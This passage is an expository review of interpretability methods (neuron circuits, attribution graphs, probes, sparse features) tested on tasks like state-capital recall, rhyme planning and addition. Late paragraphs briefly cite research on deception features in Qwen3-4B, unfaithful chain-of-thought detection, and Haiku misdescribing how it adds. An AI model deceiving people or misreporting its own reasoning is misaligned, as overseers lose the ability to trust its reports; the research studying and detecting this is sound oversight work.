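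Neurons also gave the smallest circuits when Arora and colleagues selected nodes without using the contrasting sentences. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons were competitive with SAE features. In the smaller model, enlarging the SAEs from about 16,000 to 65,000 features made little difference to circuit size.

The choice of rule seems to matter less when the nodes are larger. On the MIB benchmark, where each node is a whole attention head or MLP, Arora and colleagues measured how far faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Across five tasks, the average distance was 0.08 for both RelP and attribution patching, 0.10 for one version of integrated gradients, and 0.74 for random selection.

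If anything, the comparison favored SAEs, because their circuits could include error nodes. But verb agreement with a nearby subject is a narrow task, and the sentences follow only four templates. The experiment also didn't include transcoders, so it doesn't show whether a CLT would produce smaller or clearer circuits than neurons in the same model.

### Many edges between few neurons

A small number of nodes can still have a very large number of connections. To study these, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges on each prompt. They weighted each edge by how much of the output it accounts for:

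$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{RelP}_{s \to t}}{v_t}\,\text{RelP}_t$$

The fraction is the source's share of the target's activation $v_t$, and $\text{RelP}_t$ is the target's score for the output. If a source contributes 0.5 to a target whose activation is 2, its share is a quarter. If the target's score is 3, the edge's score is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.

They tested the edges by removing the weaker ones from the original model. RelP did best when they blocked gradients through the MLPs in between, so that each edge measured only a direct effect. This version reached more than 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. Integrated gradients and RelP with indirect effects included both did worse at every size.

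A person can't read 100,000 edges one by one. Pruned attribution graphs often have tens of thousands of edges, although the counts aren't directly comparable because the models and tests differ. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily. Their method, ADAG, is meant to solve this problem by clustering and describing neurons automatically.

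### Steering the answer about Dallas

To see whether neurons reveal intermediate steps, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Tracing back from the five most likely tokens, they kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total logit, apart from 12 that they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons. They selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with a CLT in a different model:

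| Group | Neurons | Some of their descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Multilingual; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Multilingual; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Primarily Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | All mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top prediction, and the new predictions fit the labels. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

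These interventions show that the groups can affect the answer in the expected way. They are weaker evidence that the diagram covers the main mechanism, because it leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons and the researchers knew which groups to look for.

Arora and colleagues multiplied the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron by factors from zero to two on 50 questions about state capitals. In most cases, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". They didn't need negative factors to do this, whereas Ameisen and colleagues often had to push CLT features below zero to change an answer.

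A smaller study of Gemma 2 2B, *do we need sparsity afterall*, also on *LessWrong*, took about 20 hours. It found small sets of neurons with large effects that passed checks against random neurons. Its author was less confident that people could understand these neurons, or that the results would hold for other tasks and models.

### What single neurons lose in readability

An automatic system that Choi and colleagues built in 2024 had already described the neurons in the Dallas circuit. A language model writes 20 descriptions of each neuron, and the system keeps the one that best helps another model predict the neuron's activations.

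A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign can have its own meaning. One neuron in Arora and colleagues' verb circuit is negative on plural subjects in English, such as "they", and, less consistently, positive on what seem to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. The automatic description of the positive side mentions the token "podem", and that of the negative side mentions "direct references to objects or concepts". A reader couldn't learn from either description that the neuron helps the model choose between "have" and "has". Arora and colleagues recognized the pattern by looking at the texts that activated the neuron.

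SAE and transcoder features can also get the wrong label, and they have problems with splitting and absorption. Neurons have a practical advantage because researchers can study them in any version of a model, including every checkpoint saved during training, without having to train a dictionary or fit it into memory.

A neuron graph has no reconstruction error, but it is still an incomplete explanation. Like an attribution graph, it doesn't show why an attention head read from "Dallas".

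### Training a model to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They did this so that each neuron would connect to only a few others and the neurons would form simpler circuits. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't require. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

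In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first layer detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. This circuit shows why the head attends to the opening mark as well as what it copies.

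At a given size, sparser weights make a model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of similar ability. They also tried linking sparse models to existing ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary. Without a reliable link, a simple circuit in the sparse model is weak evidence of how another model closes strings.

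### Do most neurons have one main job?

A circuit of 200 neurons can control a behavior even if nobody can say what each neuron means. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for polysemanticity in single neurons.

His main figures are for Qwen3-32B and count each neuron's "poles" separately, presumably its positive and negative sides. According to extracts on the blog thezvi, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

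Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of them. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he has now examined a random sample of 500 with modern AI tools and thinks about 70% have one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the change. The standard for "one main meaning" is a much larger source of uncertainty. Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* notes that a technical companion paper was still to come.

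The essay's best-known example is an image neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, whereas *Zoom In* had presented it as a mixture of unrelated things. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, and round shapes inhibit it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

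He calls the general pattern recursive generalization. A neuron that detects "iy" might come to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The first and last look unrelated unless you know the step between them. Superposition, by contrast, would group unrelated things. In another language model, Cammarata found a neuron that was active on "pr" and on encoded web addresses that looked random. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words too.

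Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. One neuron in the essay supposedly tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. An elaborate description like this can more easily fit almost any set of texts. A stricter test would use a description written beforehand to predict the neuron's activity on new texts, including weak activity. Gurnee and colleagues' neuron for the titles of scientific papers, which also responded to section headings, would probably fail this test.

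The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the essay a real contribution but points out that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't directly comparable. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested that the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, but he also warned in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata "may well not be right".

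Nanda's other objection is that a neuron's effect can depend on which other neurons are active, so researchers could understand each neuron separately and still not understand what they do together. This objection applies even if the 90% figure is correct. Cammarata expects the work to get easier as researchers label more of the network, because each explanation limits what the neighboring neurons could mean. His percentages don't test this, since they count neurons rather than connections. Arora and colleagues tested connections, but only on a few narrow tasks.

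The claim about neurons also leaves out much of the transformer. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need different tools for attention and the residual stream.

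## Probes and graphs compared on the same tasks

Attribution graphs take much more work than probes, whether their nodes are features or neurons. Researchers have used both kinds of method to study how models recall a fact in two steps, plan a rhyme and add two numbers. They mostly studied different models, so their measurements are rarely comparable, but the cases show what each method can and cannot find.

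### The state between Dallas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized that "Austin" follows this kind of question about Dallas.

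It would be hard to tell from a probe whether a model has identified the state a city is in. Suppose a researcher takes prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city, labels each with the state, and trains a probe on the vectors at the last token. If the training examples include Dallas, the probe can learn to match Dallas with Texas even if the model doesn't represent the state, so she has to test it on new cities. Even then, every prompt labeled "Texas" also has the answer "Austin", so a probe that seems to find the state may be detecting the answer.

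Intervening on a model helps show whether it uses what a probe detects. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped part of their probes' directions, most answers changed as intended, so those probes had picked up something the model used. But such a swap doesn't show how the concept reached the vector being edited, or whether the model also had another way to reach the answer.

In Haiku's attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed into "say Austin". The graph also has a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to combine reasoning and memory.

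Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before testing them in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" led to answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital, but it doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

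The example was also chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A rhyme chosen before the line is written

Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". These features later promote "rabbit" at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

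To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" features made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. The planned last word also affected the words leading up to it. The graph for "like" contains the same "rabbit" features, which promote features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features produced a line that led up to "habit" instead.

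Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have lacked a feature for the word.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behavior without transcoders. They used first lines from ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", and averaged the hidden states at the end of 85 lines from each family. The difference between two averages gives a steering vector:

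$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old rhyme}}\big)$$

They added $s$ to the residual stream at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Like a linear probe, the method needs labeled examples and produces one direction at one layer. It also takes little enough compute that they could test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In nearly all of them, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced the right one without steering.

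They also tested whether the second line prepares for its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the model had planned its line, it should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with a word that rhymes with "trick" more often than chance. Every model scored above chance on this test, and for lines written under steering, the models filled in the new rhyme nearly as often.

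In most models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, it also had a pronounced effect at the line break, the position that mattered in Haiku. Patching in Gemma 2 9B showed that two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets.

Simpler methods therefore confirmed the main finding in many more models than anyone had traced with a CLT, but by then researchers knew from the graph what to look for. Maar and colleagues chose the rhyme families in advance, whereas "rabbit" and "habit" appeared in the graph without anyone naming them first.

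### Couplets with little planning

Hanna and Ameisen define planning more strictly. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write both that word (forward planning) and the words that prepare for it (backward planning). When a model writes "an accountant", an "accountant" feature would have to cause the model to write both "an" and "accountant".

Of the five Qwen 3 models traced, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Setting the planning features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying its planning features by five made the word much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common and may not require a plan.

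A similar task asked how many animals remained after some had left. Small models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", the interventions had little effect, mainly because the models had few planning features to change.

Qwen 3 14B rhymed about 60% of its couplets, but its graphs suggest that it usually starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme. An attribution graph cannot show this effect on attention, so Hanna and Ameisen tested it by redirecting the attention of five heads away from the end of the first line. The models then rhymed much less often.

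Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, which is evidence of forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen found no strong evidence of backward planning. With steering on, a model was as likely to reach the new rhyme from a line written under steering as from its original line.

Maar and colleagues had found backward planning in all their models, including Qwen 3. The results may differ because Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so that only the words of the second line could point to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept both. The steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme whatever words the second line contains, which could hide a weak influence from those words. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features also misses many of them, so their steering may have changed only part of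 the plan. These models probably do prepare for a rhyme, but so slightly that only the more sensitive test detects it.

### A future word that a probe can predict

Probes can also predict words a model has not yet written. Dong and colleagues (2025) treated such predictions as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that when a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future tokens even though the task requires no planning.

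They repeated one of Dong and colleagues' experiments. Each model read the first sentence of a children's story and then wrote a sentence that introduced a new animal. They used a small neural network as a probe to predict which of four animals would appear, given only the vector at the last token of the prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama 3 8B at every layer except the first. It scored close to 0.6 for Qwen 3 8B and 32B, and less for the other Qwen models.

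Hanna and Ameisen then replaced every layer's activation at that token with activations from a prompt that had led to another animal. The model wrote the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original. The probe may have detected something correlated with the animal, such as the story's setting. The model could also have stored a plan at earlier tokens, which the patch did not change, but then the plan was not in the vector the probe read at the end of the prompt.

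The text gives little sign of planning either. One story continued with "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" would have suited many other animals. In the couplets that Maar and colleagues studied, by contrast, steering at a single token changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Probe accuracy alone could not have distinguished these cases.

### Two accounts of addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path estimates the size of the sum and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, going through a lookup table feature for 6 plus 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is not what the graph shows.

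The lookup feature is also active in texts that contain no explicit addition. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 plus 36). When Haiku predicts the year in a citation of that volume, the feature for 6 plus 9 is active. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. A researcher who trained a probe on written sums would have had no reason to test it on citations.

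Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The hidden states for numbers varied with size but also repeated at regular intervals, for example every 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the vector for a number $a$ as

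$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top}$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalized helix. Linear regression finds the matrix $C$. This is a probe in reverse, because it predicts the vector from the number instead of the number from the vector.

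A model can add numbers by representing them as angles on a circle and adding the angles, a method researchers call the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, a circle with period 10 places the last digits, 6 and 9, at 216 and 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, or the digit 5. On a circle with period 100, 36 and 59 are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to the position for 95.

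To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted vector into a run with a different first number and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. They compared this with patching the whole hidden state, its nine main directions of variation (PCA) and a polynomial fit of the same size. The table shows the largest effect of each patch at any layer of GPT-J.

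| Task | Whole hidden state | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix preserves most of what GPT-J uses for addition but less of what it uses for multiplication and the equation, so the vectors probably contain structure that the helix misses. As a control, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to numbers in random order, and it had no causal effect.

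They also worked out roughly where GPT-J does the addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. What they could not find was the step that combines the two numbers. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

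but they could not isolate this calculation in the MLPs.

The lookup table features in Haiku describe the step missing from this account. A feature for numbers ending in 6 could correspond to a short stretch of the circle with period 10, and a lookup table could approximate the addition of angles one stretch at a time. The two accounts would then describe the same computation, one in terms of features and the other in terms of angles. But Haiku may instead work differently from GPT-J. Even among the three open models, the helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama, which Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute to its gated MLPs.

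Researchers also disagree about how these three models do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded that they use a collection of heuristics in particular neurons rather than one algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that a model combines.

### Sparse features as inputs to a probe

If sparse features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe built on them should need fewer examples and be more robust to misleading data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and passed the hidden state at the last token through an SAE. They picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a linear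 probe on only those.

An SAE probe can win on some tasks by luck, so one study simulated a researcher who uses validation data to pick the best method for each task. The researcher chose once from five ordinary kinds of probe and once from the same five plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced training data, the researcher picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks when they were available, and the average score on new data was slightly lower than with the ordinary probes alone.

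SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or with very unequal classes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with ordinary logistic regression on data with wrong labels, and again found no advantage. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, the SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression.

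Readable features helped explain some failures. One probe meant to detect the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one that responded to living rooms and another that responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could also get many of the insights from their SAE probes with ordinary methods.

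The biased classifier for professors and nurses is a more favorable case for sparse features. Marks and colleagues were able to repair it because a person could recognize the features for gender and remove them. A test of accuracy doesn't measure whether people can understand and use features in this way. The 113 tasks also involved features from one layer at a time, so the results don't show whether the connections in a graph are useful.

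### Detecting faulty reasoning steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2025) compared probes with whole graphs as ways to detect mistakes in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the model's MLPs with per-layer transcoders and computed an attribution graph for every reasoning step. From each pruned graph they took statistics such as the number of active features in each layer, their activity and influence, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on these statistics to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

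The probes used the average hidden state over the same step. Other methods used only the model's output scores, including its confidence in the most likely token and "energy", a summary of all the logits. The table gives the AUROC on logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Method | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
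| Neural network probe | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Confidence | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Energy | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Graph classifier | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The graph classifier did best in every comparison, but the probes were weak baselines. They did barely better than chance, and on arithmetic a simple summary of the logits did far better than they did. Averaging over a whole step may have weakened the signal, although a probe on the last token alone did slightly worse. Errors were also rare in the logic data, at 0.2% of steps.

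It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the graph's connections. When Zhao and colleagues left out the statistics on the graph's shape, the arithmetic score fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. Leaving out the features' activity and influence lowered it to 0.88, but only influence depends on the connections. The main comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses transcoder activity without a graph, which would have separated the effects of activity and influence.

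The classifier did not transfer well to other kinds of problem. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.57 on GSM8K, below the energy score, which needs no training. A classifier trained on all three datasets did about as well as the specialized ones on arithmetic and GSM8K. Even the specialized GSM8K classifier would have to flag 80% of correct steps to catch 95% of mistakes. Zhao and colleagues say their method requires too much computation to be a practical monitor and present it as a research tool.

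Unlike a probe, the graph-based classifier can point to a possible cause of an error. Asked to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the sum by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the warning to a multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening an underactive feature.

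These are two examples, so they don't show how often such repairs would work. A feature in the last layer can only affect the output directly, and forbidding the word "Multiply" at that point might have had the same effect. The analysis also replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, and the modified model may not make the same mistakes as the original.

Other researchers have applied graphs to different kinds of unreliable output. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) uses graphs to find deception features in Qwen3-4B, and steering these features shifted the model between deceptive and honest answers. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the graphs of 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers about images, and finds that they differ on average in properties such as path length. *Detecting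 Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for individual sentences to find written reasoning that doesn't match the model's computation. Finding such differences is easier than showing that a graph detects a problem better than a good probe does.

### Choosing a method

A graph is quick to compute if transcoders for the model already exist. Hanna and Ameisen needed only seconds for the smallest Qwen 3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. If there are no transcoders, someone has to train them first. A person also has to read the graph, which usually takes much longer than computing it. A probe needs new labels for every property, but then takes very little compute to run, even on millions of prompts.

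Probes and graphs can also be used together. A graph normally starts from an output token, but a hidden goal might influence a whole conversation without determining any one token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest using a probe to find a direction for such behavior, checking that the direction has a causal effect, and tracing the graph back from it.

| | Probe | Katz and Belinkov's flow graph | Attribution graph |
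|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Examples labeled with the property | None | None in advance, but someone has to label the features afterwards |
| Layers covered | Usually one | All, at the last token | All, at every token |
| Causal evidence | None without an intervention | None without an intervention | Exact direct effects in the local replacement model; claims about the original need interventions |
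| Cost per prompt | Almost nothing beyond the ordinary run | One run, plus applying the logit lens to each node | Seconds to minutes on models up to 14 billion parameters, plus time to read the graph |
| Scope beyond one prompt | Prompts similar to the training data | None, unless researchers combine many graphs | Fixed weights between features, with interference |
| Typical false positive | A property that is readable but unused, such as the future animal | A node labeled "Tokyo" that the answer doesn't depend on | A path in the transcoders that the original model doesn't use |
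| Typical miss | A concept nobody thought to label, or one stored in a form the probe can't read | Earlier steps at other tokens, and vectors the logit lens can't read | Why attention read from a token, and anything inside an error node |
| Question it suits | Do these prompts differ in a property that the hidden states reveal? | Which heads and neurons are worth testing on this prompt? | Which intermediate steps might have led to this answer? |
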